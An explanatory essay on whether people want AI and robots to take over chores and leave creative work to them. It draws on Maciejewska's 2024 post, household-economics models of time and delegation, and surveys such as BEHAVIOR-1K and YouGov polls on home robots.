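# Which Tasks People Want Automated and Which Creative Work They Want to Keep

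## The complaint that AI makes art while people still do the dishes

A popular complaint about artificial intelligence (AI) is that companies have built programs that write, draw and compose, which many people like doing themselves, while people still have to do the housework that many of them dislike. These programs are generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. The complaint is older than these systems, but its best-known wording comes from a social media post of 29 March 2024 by the writer Joanna Maciejewska.

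Maciejewska draws and writes fantasy and other speculative fiction. In the post, which Hidde de Vries reproduces in full from Threads, she argued that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," she wrote, so that she could do art and writing, not the other way round.

A day later she clarified that she wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as taxes, and to leave alone what they love doing and what, in her view, makes them human. She was not asking for an actual laundry robot, the news site Upworthy reported. Much of the later argument ignores this clarification. Laundry and dishes stood for drudgery in general, and on that reading, a program that completes a tax return would address her complaint as well as a robot that does housework.

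The post, which she also published on X, drew nearly 3 million views there in less than a week, according to Upworthy. By 16 June 2024 the line was circulating as a Facebook meme, which a blogger at Assistant Village Idiot declined to forward for fear of seeming to agree with it (*Laundry, Dishes, Art, Writing*, 2024). It also spread on LinkedIn, and the podcast TRC devoted an episode to it, *Why Can't AI Do Laundry and Dishes?* In *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores*, Romero (2025) complained of having to see it yet again and reported 88,000 likes, up from 35,000 when Romero began writing the essay, so a fresh copy was probably circulating. The quotation collection WIST (2026) added it in February 2026.

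The wish for machines to do the housework is decades old. In *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?*, on the British Academy's blog, Hertog and Hollis (2022) find it in Robert Heinlein's 1957 novel *The Door into Summer*. Heinlein's inventor sets out to build household robots because almost nobody has thought seriously about housework, which the inventor reckons is at least half of all the work in the world. *Artificial artists*, a column in the computing magazine The MagPi, connects the same wish with a 1967 production by IBM and the puppeteer Jim Henson, which had the slogan that machines should work and people should think. In the columnist's version, computers take out the trash and wash up while people sit on the beach, make up music and paint.

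None of this measures what people in general want. Likes and views come from people who spend time on social media, and the complaint is flattering to anyone who writes or draws. Justin Harper, the editor of an advertising magazine, partly admitted this in Campaign Middle East's *I want AI to do my laundry and dishes, not my writing*. Harper described writing and making images as tasks that humans like to do, then added that this was true at least for writers and designers.

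### Four claims in one sentence

The post packs several claims together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. People want chores automated. Surveys can test this by asking about named tasks, one at a time. Dalvi (2025), in *Why AI Can't Do Your Laundry*, words the wish more carefully than most: people want machines to take the boring parts of life that bring neither money nor fulfilment.

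2. People want to keep creative work. This does not follow from the wish to be rid of chores, since a person could happily hand over both the dishes and the company newsletter. Nor is creative work the only kind that people want to keep. Dalvi points out that plumbers, welders and carpenters mostly like their trades, so "manual" and "unwanted" do not mean the same thing.

3. AI developed in the opposite order. This is a claim about machines, and nobody's preferences bear on it. For housework it looks plainly right so far: in August 2026 a humanoid housekeeper for hire in San Francisco at $30 an hour still had a person steering it remotely, according to De La Cruz (2026), in *Would You Hire a Humanoid Robot to Clean Your Home?* For paperwork it is less clear.

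4. The mismatch affects which tools people take up. Maciejewska did not say this, but it matters to anyone who builds or sells such tools. If people act on what they say, they should be eager for machines that do chores and slow to use machines that write. Purchases and usage records can show whether they do.

The complaint can be right about some of these and wrong about others. In November 2026 the German data journalist Jan Eggers opened a blog post, *Kann KI endlich den Haushalt machen?* (Can AI finally do the housework?), with a close paraphrase of Maciejewska's line and remarked that things had so far gone the other way. But Eggers (2026) also reports having handed much of the tedious bookkeeping of freelance work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. Eggers still warns against simply giving a tax return or an expense claim to a chatbot, because it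 may answer the same open question differently each time and may make up facts. Those are bad faults in a routine task that should produce the same correct result every month. So AI has begun to take over some of the drudgery Maciejewska had in mind, though not washing the dishes.

### The washing-machine objection

The most common reply to the post is that machines for laundry and dishes have existed for decades. Dalvi writes that AI cannot do the laundry if "AI" means software trained on large amounts of data, but that technology can. The newsletter A Clear Lens makes the same point and adds that the washing machine did not turn everyone into poets.

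The history gives the objection considerable support. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on preparing meals, laundry and cleaning in 1900, compared with 18 hours in 1975. It also describes a 1945–46 study in which the Rural Electrification Authority compared laundry with and without electrical equipment among 12 farm wives. The surviving details are about one of them, a Mrs. Verett. Without electricity, she took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load and 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a heated water supply, she took 41 minutes to wash it and 1.75 hours to iron it. Her pedometer showed that she walked 3,181 feet to do the wash without electricity and 332 feet with it.

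These are one woman's figures, and Greenwood and colleagues call the amount of time that appliances freed "somewhat speculative". Her old method was not fully manual, since she already had a gas-powered washing machine. Still, the cut from eight and a half hours to under two and a half is large.

These machines also came with a promise close to Maciejewska's wish. In 1912 Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would free women's energy for "broader, more constructive fields". A 1930s advertisement for a Dublin appliance store, reprinted in *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024), offered the mistress of the home freedom "to rest and read". *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot* (English, 2026) uses the same history to argue for the opposite of the objectors' conclusion. It argues that the inventions that did most for ordinary people took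 over unpaid work, and that another such invention is overdue.

Defenders of the post answer that the appliances do only part of the job. Harper wrote in Campaign Middle East that someone still has to load and unload them, then dry things and put them away. Romero, who dislikes the quotation, agrees on this point and sees little use in automation that leaves a person carrying plates to the dishwasher and then to the drying rack.

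Christine Frederick, an American pioneer of household efficiency, ran time-and-motion studies in her own test kitchen. Adamopoulou and colleagues relate that around 1912 she divided dishwashing into three steps: scraping and stacking, washing, and drying and putting away. A modern dishwasher does the washing and most of the drying, but a person still has to scrape, stack and put away the dishes. Laundry divides similarly, with a machine washing and drying the clothes while a person sorts, loads, folds and carries them. Mrs. Verett's laundry times fit this pattern. Her washing time fell by more than four fifths, while her ironing time, when she still had to guide the iron by hand, fell by about three fifths and came to make up most of the time that remained.

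For 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives an average of about 10 minutes a day for laundry and 9 for cleaning up the kitchen, across everyone aged 15 and over. Only about one person in six did laundry on any given day, and those who did spent just over an hour on it. Women averaged 16 minutes of laundry a day and men 4. The survey records only a person's main activity, so these figures should leave out most of the time when the machine runs while its owner does something else, and roughly measure the labour that appliances have not removed.

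The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks engineers never bothered with housework. It is much weaker against someone who wants the chore gone, and weakest against Maciejewska's clarified version, in which laundry was only an example. The point about the missing poets concerns how people spend freed time, and it could hold even in a household where machines did every chore.

### Some distinctions

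Part of this quarrel comes from the word "task". A task is one distinct activity, such as folding laundry or drafting a report, and a job or a household involves many. Dalvi gives the example of the tractor, which took over much of the labour on a traditional farm without replacing the farmer. The tasks that remain can be better or worse than the ones automated. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of twelve copywriters whose accounts the journalist Brian Merchant collected. This copywriter had built a career on drafting, which AI took over. They described going from being a valued professional to editing AI output, and called the effect dehumanizing.

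Automation, in the strict sense, means that a machine does a task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that a machine helps while a person still does the task and is responsible for it. Whether a dishwasher automates a task or only helps with it depends on how the task is defined. It automates washing plates, but it only helps with the larger job of clearing the table, washing the dishes and putting them away. People who tell Maciejewska that her wish came true decades ago are thinking of the washing, while those who reply that they still do the dishes are thinking of the whole job.

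A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, while observed use is what they do with the tools they have, as shown in purchases or usage records. The two agree in the case of lawn care: *Why Automate This?* (2025), a study of which domestic activities people would give to robots, cites research in which people showed less demand for automating it and also less often adopted the robots that exist. But they can also differ, as when a man tells a pollster that writing should stay human and that same evening asks a chatbot for a birthday card verse. His answer and his behaviour are evidence of different things, since he gives up nothing by answering the pollster, but writing the verse himself would take another half an hour.

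The last distinction is between chores and expressive work. A chore is a task people do for its result and would usually be content to have someone else do. Expressive work is writing, art, music or a personal message whose value depends partly on who made it. A towel is just as clean whoever washed it, but a letter of condolence loses something if the recipient learns that the sender did not write it.

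### Cooking, laundry and typing

This last distinction divides single activities as often as it separates one activity from another. Cooking is the obvious example. Harper listed cooking dinner with housework and tax returns as unwanted tasks, and one person who replied to Maciejewska wanted AI to clean the floors and windows and perhaps be a chef as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts food and drink preparation as a household activity alongside laundry, and at 34 minutes a day it takes more than three times as long. Yet plenty of people cook for pleasure or for someone in particular, and making a birthday cake has more in common with the condolence letter than with the towel.

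Designers have tried to work with this mixture of enjoyable and tedious steps. *Designing everyday automation with well-being in mind* (2020) describes a design for preparing food that deliberately prolongs the enjoyable steps, such as juicing, and shortens the cleaning. The design reflects a worry about what people give up when a machine takes over a whole activity. In *Understanding and Designing Automation with Peoples' Wellbeing in Mind*, Klapperich, Uhde and Hassenzahl (2019) ran four studies on what they call the experiential costs of everyday automation, and mention the coffeemaker that does everything at the press of a button. A survey that asks whether people want "cooking" automated can't show whether they feel differently about making a weekday pasta, making a Sunday roast and scrubbing the pan.

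Some people enjoy doing laundry. *Love & Laundry* (Sklar, 2026) describes the pleasure of pressing one's face into a hot towel and the feeling of control that comes from having made dirty clothes clean. Sklar takes fierce pride in her daughter's soft pajamas, and she does not seem to mind that a machine dries them. Romero goes further and argues that chores hold a hidden joy for people who stop seeing them as chores, because they are the most common way a person acts on the world. That may well be true of some people, but it gives little reason to refuse a machine to those who have tried this and still hate folding.

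Writing also mixes expressive work with chores. In May 2026 the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Literature, drew angry reactions after acknowledging in an interview the benefits of AI for research and brainstorming. According to the machine translation in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Olga Tokarczuk, 2018 Nobel Prize winner in literature, draws anti-AI flak* (2026), she also said that after all these years typing itself physically exhausts her. A novel is clearly expressive work, but few readers would care who typed it. Looking up facts is perhaps a chore too. Brainstorming is harder to classify, and her critics evidently thought she should not delegate it to AI.

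## How a person decides whether to hand over a task

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when they tried to separate household work from leisure. Margaret Reid proposed a test in *Economics of Household Production* (1934): an activity is productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". Ironmonger's *Household Production and the Household Economy* gives the example of a meal, where preparing it is productive because a hired cook could do it, but eating it is not. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis still uses the test, which it calls the "third person" criterion. It counts child care as household production because many parents pay for it, and excludes watching television because nobody would pay someone else to do it for them.

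The test shows only that someone else could do a task. A poem passes because one person can pay another to write verses, but that does not mean a poet wants to hire anyone. The test also works poorly for tasks that people do in order to learn. Ironmonger points out that nobody learns the piano by paying someone else to take the lessons, and a student likewise doesn't learn by having someone else write an essay. Wood, in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects more broadly that the test imposes a market standard on activity outside the market. Ironmonger keeps the market standard but widens it, so that an activity also counts if a household could get the same thing by renting equipment, such as a folding robot, instead of hiring a maid.

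### What an hour costs

Gary Becker supplied a way to compare the cost of keeping a task with the cost of handing it over. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' own time to produce what they want, such as a meal or an evening at the theatre. The household has one budget instead of separate budgets for money and time, because its members can turn hours into money by working more. If they earn a constant wage w, the budget is:

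spending on goods + w × hours not spent at work = other income + w × all hours available

So the full cost of anything the household produces is the price of the goods that go into it plus w times the hours it takes. Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $6 of ingredients and an hour, while a delivered one costs $21 and takes six minutes to order and unpack. If an hour is worth $20, the full cost is $26 for cooking and $23 for delivery. If an hour is worth $10, it is $16 for cooking and $22 for delivery. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) concludes that, of two otherwise identical households, the one whose time is worth more is more likely to buy the substitute.

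Machines can also lead people to take back a task they once paid someone else to do. Becker notes that shaves were an important part of American barbers' sales in the 1920s and a negligible part by the 1950s, because men had bought safety and electric razors and shaved at home. The barber had done the shaving, but the customer still had to travel to the shop and wait. A machine that needs long instructions or close checking likewise takes up the time of the person who hands over the task.

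Wages are only a rough guide to what an hour is worth. Becker notes that time is often worth less in the evenings and on weekends, when many firms are closed. He cites a liner that advertised its five-day Atlantic crossing as saving businessmen time because it included a weekend. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) recommends asking people directly, for example how much they would pay for leisure time.

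### What the doing is worth

Gronau (1976) disagreed with Becker's view that economists could do without the concept of leisure. He argued in *Leisure, Home Production and Work* that work at home and leisure should be kept separate because they respond differently when people's circumstances change. But some activities are partly both, and for these it helps to separate the value of the result from the value of the time spent on the activity.

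*Notes on time use* (Pollak, 1999) describes a person who lives alone and wants a home-cooked meal and a clean house. If a paid worker provides both, the resident values only the meal and the clean house. If the resident does the work, the time spent cooking and the time spent cleaning matter too. Two people with the same kitchen and the same wish for good meals and clean floors will therefore divide their time differently if one likes cooking more, relative to cleaning, than the other does.

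The economists F. Thomas Juster and Frank Stafford called this direct liking for an activity "process benefits". "Process value" is perhaps a better name, because the value can be negative. Pollak stresses that we have no reason to presume an hour of cooking or cleaning makes anyone happier.

Surveys give some idea of which activities score well. *Measuring Social Well-Being (SWB) in Real Time* (Robinson and Tracy, 2015) compares Americans' ratings from three periods. In 1975, about 2,000 people rated how much they enjoyed 22 activities in general, from 0 (dislike a great deal) to 10 (enjoy a great deal). Cleaning the house averaged 4.2 and preparing meals 6.2, while activities with children scored above 8.5. In 1985, people instead rated what they had done the day before, and laundry came close to the bottom. In a government survey in 2010–13, people rated activities on five separate feelings,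 including happiness, stress and tiredness. Paid work and household bills came out worst, with bills last, below laundry and cleaning. That fits Maciejewska's clarification, where she gave taxes as her example of a hated task.

These ratings can't be converted into dollars, and they depend on how researchers ask. Television scored about 6 when people rated it in general in 1975, but 7.8 when they rated the previous day's viewing in 1985. Robinson and Tracy suggest that people may think most television is a waste of time and still have liked what they watched last night. The samples were different, so the gap could have other causes. But someone's general opinion of ironing may also be a poor guide to how they feel while ironing.

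### A formula for delegating

These ideas combine into a formula for what a person gains by handing over one task:

Gain from delegating = v(h − s) − p·h − c − a

- v is the value of a free hour, in dollars: what the person would get from the best other use of it.
- h is the number of hours the task takes when the person does it.
- s is the number of hours the person still spends on it after handing it over, on instructing, loading, checking and correcting.
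- p is the process value per hour, in dollars.
- c is the price of having the machine do the task once. The price of a machine bought outright has to be spread over all the times it will do the task.
- a is the loss, in dollars, because the result is worse or is no longer the person's own work. It is negative if the machine does the job better.

If p and a are both zero, only Becker's comparison is left: delegating pays when the hours saved are worth more than the price. Grouping the terms differently makes the role of enjoyment easier to see:

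Gain = (v − p)h − v·s − c − a

A person can gain from handing over a task even if they don't dislike it. They need to value a free hour more than an hour of the task, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of delegating, such as the machine's price and the work of supervising it. If they value an hour of the task more than a free hour, they lose by delegating even if the machine costs nothing and needs no supervision, unless its result is better than their own. This loss grows with the length of the task.

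The next three cases are illustrative, with invented numbers and a free hour worth $20.

| Task | h | s | p | c | a | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 1 | 0.1 | −$5 | $10 | $0 | +$13 |
| Routine report | 3 | 0.5 | $0 | $1 | $2 | +$47 |
| Poem | 3 | 0.25 | $25 | $1 | $30 | −$51 |

Handing over the laundry saves a person nine tenths of an hour, worth $18, and unpleasantness they would pay $5 to avoid. At a price of $10, they come out $13 ahead, but the gain disappears if the price reaches $23. The humanoid housekeeper for hire in San Francisco costs $30 an hour, so even if it folded as fast as they do, it would leave them $7 worse off, and they could turn it down while sincerely wanting the chore gone.

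Handing over the report saves the person two and a half hours, worth $50, against $3 in price and lost quality. They would still gain if checking took two and three quarter hours, almost as long as writing the report. Undetected mistakes are a greater risk than slow checking. If a rises above $49, the person loses by handing the report over, and a made-up figure in a client's accounts could easily cost more than that.

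Delegating the poem frees time worth $55, but the writer gives up $75 of enjoyment and another $30 because the poem is no longer theirs. Even if the machine were free, needed no supervision and caused no loss of quality or authorship, the writer would still be $15 worse off. With the other original numbers unchanged, delegating is worthwhile only if p falls below $8 an hour.

The report and the poem are both writing, but they are at opposite ends, with laundry in between. A survey question about "writing" is therefore too broad, as is one about "cooking". The birthday card verse probably falls between the report and the poem. If a free chatbot saves a man 24 minutes, and he neither likes nor dislikes writing verse, he gains by using it as long as having written the verse himself is worth less than $8 to him.

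In practice p and a are hard to separate. The pleasure of finding a rhyme counts toward p and the pride of having written the poem counts toward a, but someone who says they "enjoy writing" may mean either. Counting the same satisfaction under both would make creative work look harder to give up than it is. Housework raises a related problem. *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says that discussions of the value of housework have lacked a clear formal distinction between housework as an input and housework as something people like or dislike in itself.

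### Lubars and Tan's survey

The economists had paid help and household appliances in mind. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied the same decision for AI more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They proposed that four factors affect how far people want to delegate a task:

- Motivation covers enjoyment, the wish to master the task and its importance to the person. It overlaps with p, though the formula has no separate term for learning.
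- Difficulty covers effort, expertise and the need for creativity or social skills. The formula has only hours.
- Risk covers the cost and likelihood of failure, and whether someone has to answer for it.
- Trust covers whether the AI is able to do the task, can explain itself and acts in the person's interest. In the formula, risk and low trust both raise s and a, because a person who doubts the machine will check more and expect a worse result.

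Price is not among the factors.

To test the framework, Lubars and Tan collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each participant a random task to rate on five-point scales. Participants then chose one of four levels of delegation: no AI, a human leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, or full automation. Half considered doing the task themselves, and half considered asking someone else to do it, as with a cancer diagnosis. Lubars and Tan kept 992 responses, about five for each task in each of these two versions.

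Few people chose full automation. The most common answer in both versions was a human leading with AI help, and on average people did not favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks. Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks given to someone else). People were less willing to delegate their own tasks when they thought those tasks needed social skills (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22).

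Two results do not fit the formula well. The effort a task required did not correlate significantly with people's willingness to delegate their own tasks, although they should normally gain more by delegating a longer task. One likely reason is that people expected machines to fail at demanding work. Intrinsic motivation, the closest measure to p, had a correlation of only −0.10 with delegation, which was no longer significant once Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests. But each participant rated only one task, so the study could not show whether the same person keeps the tasks they like and hands over those they dislike. Later surveys of chores and paid work have found a clearer link between enjoyment of a task and willingness to hand it over.

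One pair of tasks does show the expected pattern. Reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 4.8 out of 5 for intrinsic motivation and 1.8 on the four-step delegation scale. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 2.6 for motivation and 3.0 for delegation, although people considered it riskier. Trust in the machine's ability differed less, at 3.2 for the stories and 3.6 for the meeting. Lubars and Tan conclude that motivation appears to be the deciding factor for this pair, but only about five people rated each task, so the comparison is better read as an illustration.

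People also disagreed a great deal about the same task, especially when they imagined doing it themselves. Breaking up with a romantic partner and cleaning the house were among the most contentious tasks. The disagreement about cleaning is easy to understand, since people differ in how much they value a free hour and how much they dislike scrubbing.

Most answers fell into the two middle levels, so Lubars and Tan recommended finer choices for shared control. The Human Agency Scale, from a later survey of workers, is finer, with five levels of human involvement from H1 (none) to H5 (essential throughout). Researchers now also ask people to rate their automation desire directly, meaning how much they want a machine to do a given task for them.

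The finding about trust has probably aged the most. In 2019 few people had used a machine that could write a passable report, and Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change over time. Better machines reduce the hours of checking and the loss of quality, but they do not change how much a poet enjoys writing. Lubars and Tan wrote in their introduction that an aspiring writer is unlikely to get the same satisfaction from handing over the writing, however good machine text becomes.

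### Habit, other people and employers

Hardly anyone works out the value of an hour before folding a shirt. Becker allowed for this, arguing in a footnote that even impulsive or habit-bound households would tend to change their working hours in the predicted direction when earnings changed. That may be true of households in general, but it does little to explain one man who irons by hand because he always has. Habit can also change p itself. Juster, Courant and Dow (1981), in *A Theoretical Framework For The Measurement Of Well‐Being*, note that the satisfaction people get from an activity may adapt to their constraints. A person with no alternative to folding may have stopped minding it, and might mind it much more after a month with a machine.

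The formula also covers only one person. Pollak points out that spouses may care how each other spends time, because they want a fair division of housework or have absorbed ideas about which tasks suit men and women. The partner who folds the laundry may not control the money, and Pollak cites evidence that household spending depends on which partner controls it. With a condolence letter, the recipient's judgement is the one that matters, and experiments on authorship try to measure it. The formula includes that judgement only as far as the sender cares about it or fears being found out.

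In paid work, an employer or client often makes the choice, and their calculation leaves out p. Suppose that a greeting card company pays a poet $20 an hour to write the poem in the table. Using a machine would save the company $55 in wages and cost it $1, so it gains if it values the loss in quality at less than $54. Even if it agrees with the poet that the loss is $30, it gains $24 by automating a task that the poet would have kept. The poet's enjoyment affects the company only indirectly, for instance if people who like their work accept lower pay, or resign when the job turns into editing. Conversely, an employee who would happily give the routine report to a chatbot may have an employer who forbids it, because the company would have to answer for the mistakes.

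## Which chores people want machines to do at home

Researchers can test the housework half of the complaint by asking people how much they want to be rid of particular chores. To choose everyday activities for testing simulated household robots, a robotics group based at Stanford surveyed ordinary Americans on a large scale (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *BEHAVIOR-1K*). Designers of earlier tests had picked the tasks themselves.

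### The BEHAVIOR-1K survey

Li and colleagues started with 540 activities from three time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their days. Such surveys miss jobs that come up rarely, so the team added titles from WikiHow, a website with more than 180,000 practical guides. They then removed duplicates and activities their simulator could not represent, which left 2,090. About 200 of these were cleaning jobs, and more than 200 involved cooking.

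The participants came from Mechanical Turk, as Lubars and Tan's had. Each participant rated a batch of 50 activities from 1 to 10 on "how much you want a robot to do this activity for you", and every activity got 50 ratings. In a pilot, Li and colleagues replaced "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" and found no significant difference in the answers, so the ratings probably don't depend much on what people think of robots. The team repeated four questions in every questionnaire and rejected anyone who, on at least two of them, gave answers more than two points apart.

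People most wanted robots to do cleaning, such as washing the floor, scrubbing the bathroom floor and cleaning the bathtub, and least wanted them to take over games and other recreation. Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, so people were keen to hand over some activities and quite unwilling to hand over others. The overall mean was 5.16, slightly below the middle of the scale, and the scores give no evidence of a general wish for robots to take over daily life.

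Li and colleagues report 1,461 respondents. *Why Automate This?*, which reanalyses the survey, gives 1,949 for what it calls the full set of responses and does not explain the difference. The larger number may include questionnaires that Li and colleagues rejected, or it may count some people twice. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings, and each questionnaire collected 50 ratings, so there were about 2,090 questionnaires. That is more than either number of respondents, so some people must have filled in more than one.

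Because of the simulator's limits, Li and colleagues left out of their survey activities that involve creating or consuming media, such as reading a book, and activities that involve other people or live animals. Respondents therefore couldn't rate a robot that writes stories or puts a child to bed. The survey can show which chores people most want to be rid of, but not whether they would rather keep writing and art, as Maciejewska would.

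### Cooking, and cleaning up afterwards

To find out why people want some activities automated more than others, *Why Automate This?* compares the ratings with two US government datasets from 2021, the American Time Use Survey and its well-being module. In the module, some of the survey's respondents rate, from 0 to 6, how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they felt during three activities from the previous day, and how meaningful each activity was.

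The researchers sorted the detailed robot tasks by hand into the government's broader categories. Changing the sheets, for example, counted as interior cleaning. They averaged the robot ratings within each category, then ranked the categories by desire for a robot, by time spent and by each feeling. They left out paid work.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no consistent relationship. By this measure, desire for a robot had a correlation of 0.03 with time spent, −0.36 with happiness and 0.30 with pain. The correlations with meaningfulness (−0.21), stress (0.22), sadness (0.08) and tiredness (0.07) were not statistically significant. People therefore tended to want robots for activities associated with less happiness and more pain, regardless of how long those activities took.

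These figures cover leisure as well as housework. The table shows ten of the 20 household activities in *Why Automate This?* and their ranks among all 20 for desire for a robot, time spent, happiness and pain. A rank of 1 is the highest.

| Household activity | Desire for a robot | Time | Happiness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior cleaning | 1 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Kitchen and food clean-up | 2 | 5 | 18 | 7 |
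| Interior cleaning | 3 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Lawn, garden and houseplants | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Laundry | 7 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Sewing and mending | 13 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Home security | 15 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Household organization and planning | 17 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Food presentation | 19 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Cooking | 20 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Cooking takes more time than any other household activity, and it is the one people least want a robot to do. They are much more willing to have a robot clean up afterwards. This difference fits the American enjoyment ratings from 1975, and we would expect it if people value the process of cooking more than the process of scrubbing pans.

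Of Maciejewska's two examples, dishes belong to kitchen clean-up, which is near the top of the list, while laundry is seventh. Laundry also ranks low for pain, perhaps because the washing machine has already removed the most painful part.

Household planning is an exception to the general pattern. It makes people rather unhappy, but they show little desire to give it to a robot. One possible explanation is that people find it tedious to organize a family's week but still want to decide what goes into it. A simpler one is that they picture a robot that does physical work and can't see how it would help with planning.

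The lack of a link with time may be partly because people enjoy some long tasks. Automating a long afternoon of cooking would save hours, but someone who loves to cook would rather keep doing it. The time measure also averages over the whole population, including people who did not do the activity that day. Golf therefore comes to about 0.02 hours a day, even though people who play spend nearly three hours on it. A low figure can mean that an activity is quick or that few people do it.

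The consultancy Altman Solon found cooking and security among the five features people most wanted from a humanoid home robot, along with cleaning, laundry and deliveries, although cooking comes last in the table and home security also ranks low. The survey behind the table had people rate single tasks, while Altman Solon's had them think about a machine they might own. A buyer may well give more weight to the hours a robot would save every week. Altman Solon also described cooking as help with meals, from chopping to basic recipes, which leaves a person in charge of dinner.

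Many people are open to getting recipes or cooking advice from a chatbot. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults, 25% had used AI for this, another 34% would consider it, and 35% would not. The BEHAVIOR-1K list includes more than 200 cooking activities, so a single average hides differences in how much people want help with each one. Li and colleagues mention cooking large feasts among the things people want robots to do.

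### Men, women and income

*Why Automate This?* also found that women's desire for a robot correlated most strongly with stress (0.32), while men's correlated most strongly, and negatively, with happiness (−0.36). The paper concludes that women want to automate what stresses them and men want to automate what makes them unhappy.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds. Among women, the correlation with happiness was −0.27, close to the figure for men, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap for stress is much wider, since the correlation among men was only 0.02. But if stress explained why the sexes differ, women should rank an activity higher than men do when it stresses them more than it stresses men. The researchers tested this and found a correlation of 0.00.

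Men's and women's preferences differed more clearly according to who does each chore. Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs, gardening, and heating and cooling higher. Across all the activities, the gap between men's and women's desire for a robot had a correlation of −0.42 with the gap in the time they spend, so men were relatively keen to automate the activities they do less of than women. A laundry robot, for example, would save women far more time than men.

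The researchers suggest that people may want "someone or something" to do these activities for them. People may also avoid chores they dislike. If the partner who minds laundry less ends up doing most of it, the person who most wants it automated will often be the one who rarely does it. Pollak's point about fairness between spouses applies here too, since a robot could reduce one partner's work and prevent arguments about who should do it.

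The results by income are harder to use. Middle-income people wanted a robot more for activities that brought less happiness (correlation −0.29) and for those that brought less meaning (−0.31). No correlation was significant for people with low or high incomes. Oddly, compared with the general population, high earners seemed keener to automate activities that made them happier, and people on low incomes seemed keener to automate activities they found more meaningful.

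Both patterns were at or just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to *Why Automate This?*, only 35 of the robot survey's respondents had high incomes. If each rated one batch of 50 activities, they gave 1,750 ratings in total, fewer than one for each activity on the list. That is too few to conclude that high earners want robots to do the activities they enjoy.

### How far to trust the correlations

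The correlation of −0.36 compares activities rather than individuals, because one group of Americans rated the robots and another kept the time diaries and reported their feelings. Activities that make Americans less happy on average tend to be ones that the first group would more readily give to a robot. The correlation doesn't show whether a man who hates mopping wants a robot more than his neighbour who finds it soothing. *Why Automate This?* acknowledges this limit, and its researchers hope to ask the same people about their time, feelings and wish for automation.

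The relationship is also modest. A correlation of −0.36 means the happiness ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the desire ranking. Whether people want a robot for an activity depends mostly on other things, such as how dirty or dangerous it is, or whether they can imagine a machine doing it well.

The main comparison also tests 42 correlations, covering seven measures in each of six groups of people. Six passed the usual 5% threshold, while chance alone would produce about two. The result for pain, with a p-value of 0.04, could easily be one of those two. The result for happiness is more secure, with a p-value of 0.01 in the general population. It recurs among men and middle-income people, but these groups overlap with the general population, so they don't confirm it independently.

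The ranks of the 20 household activities alone have the same correlation with happiness, −0.36, as the full set, which includes leisure. This makes it less likely that the happiness result only reflects people enjoying sports and not wanting robots to play for them. Among the household activities, the correlation with pain is 0.27 and with time 0.19. With only 20 activities, none of these correlations would be significant, so they are only a reason to take the pattern seriously. The 1975 ratings, which come from different data, point the same way.

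### Who wants a household robot at all

People who say they want a chore automated may still not want a machine in the house. YouGov (2025) asked about this more directly in January 2025, just after manufacturers had shown prototypes at the CES trade fair. Of the 1,247 American adults surveyed, 38% were interested in a robot to help with household tasks. Interest was higher among men (43%) than women (33%), which is a little surprising given that women do most of the housework.

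In the same poll, 93% preferred robotic help for cleaning floors, 87% for dishwashing, and 86% each for laundry and organizing the home. YouGov does not say who answered this question, but only 38% of all adults are interested in a household robot, so these figures probably cover only those who had expressed interest. If so, the share of all adults who want a robot's help is about 35% for floors and about 33% each for laundry and dishes.

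Another survey somewhat supports the lower reading. In YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*, 18% said they would most likely choose a robot vacuum if price were no concern, and 28% an upright one. People could pick only one type, so some who chose an upright might also be happy to own a robot. Still, 18% is far below 93%, even though robot vacuums already exist and do the chore at the top of the list.

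Price deters many people from buying a household robot. In YouGov's January poll, 32% would spend less than $500 on one, 20% between $501 and $1,000, and 24% between $1,001 and $5,000. Among people earning more than $80,000 a year, 38% would pay between $1,001 and $5,000, compared with 14% of those earning under $40,000. This fits Becker's view that people whose time is worth more will pay more to save it, but higher earners can also afford to spend more.

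Interest may have grown since then, but most consumers are unwilling to pay the expected price of a humanoid robot. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) reports an Altman Solon survey of more than 1,000 American consumers, in which 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot and 68% were unwilling to pay more than $5,000. The company Figure AI was aiming for a price of $20,000 for its humanoid, Figure 03. The rise in interest from 38% to 65% doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds, since the two polls asked about different machines in different words.

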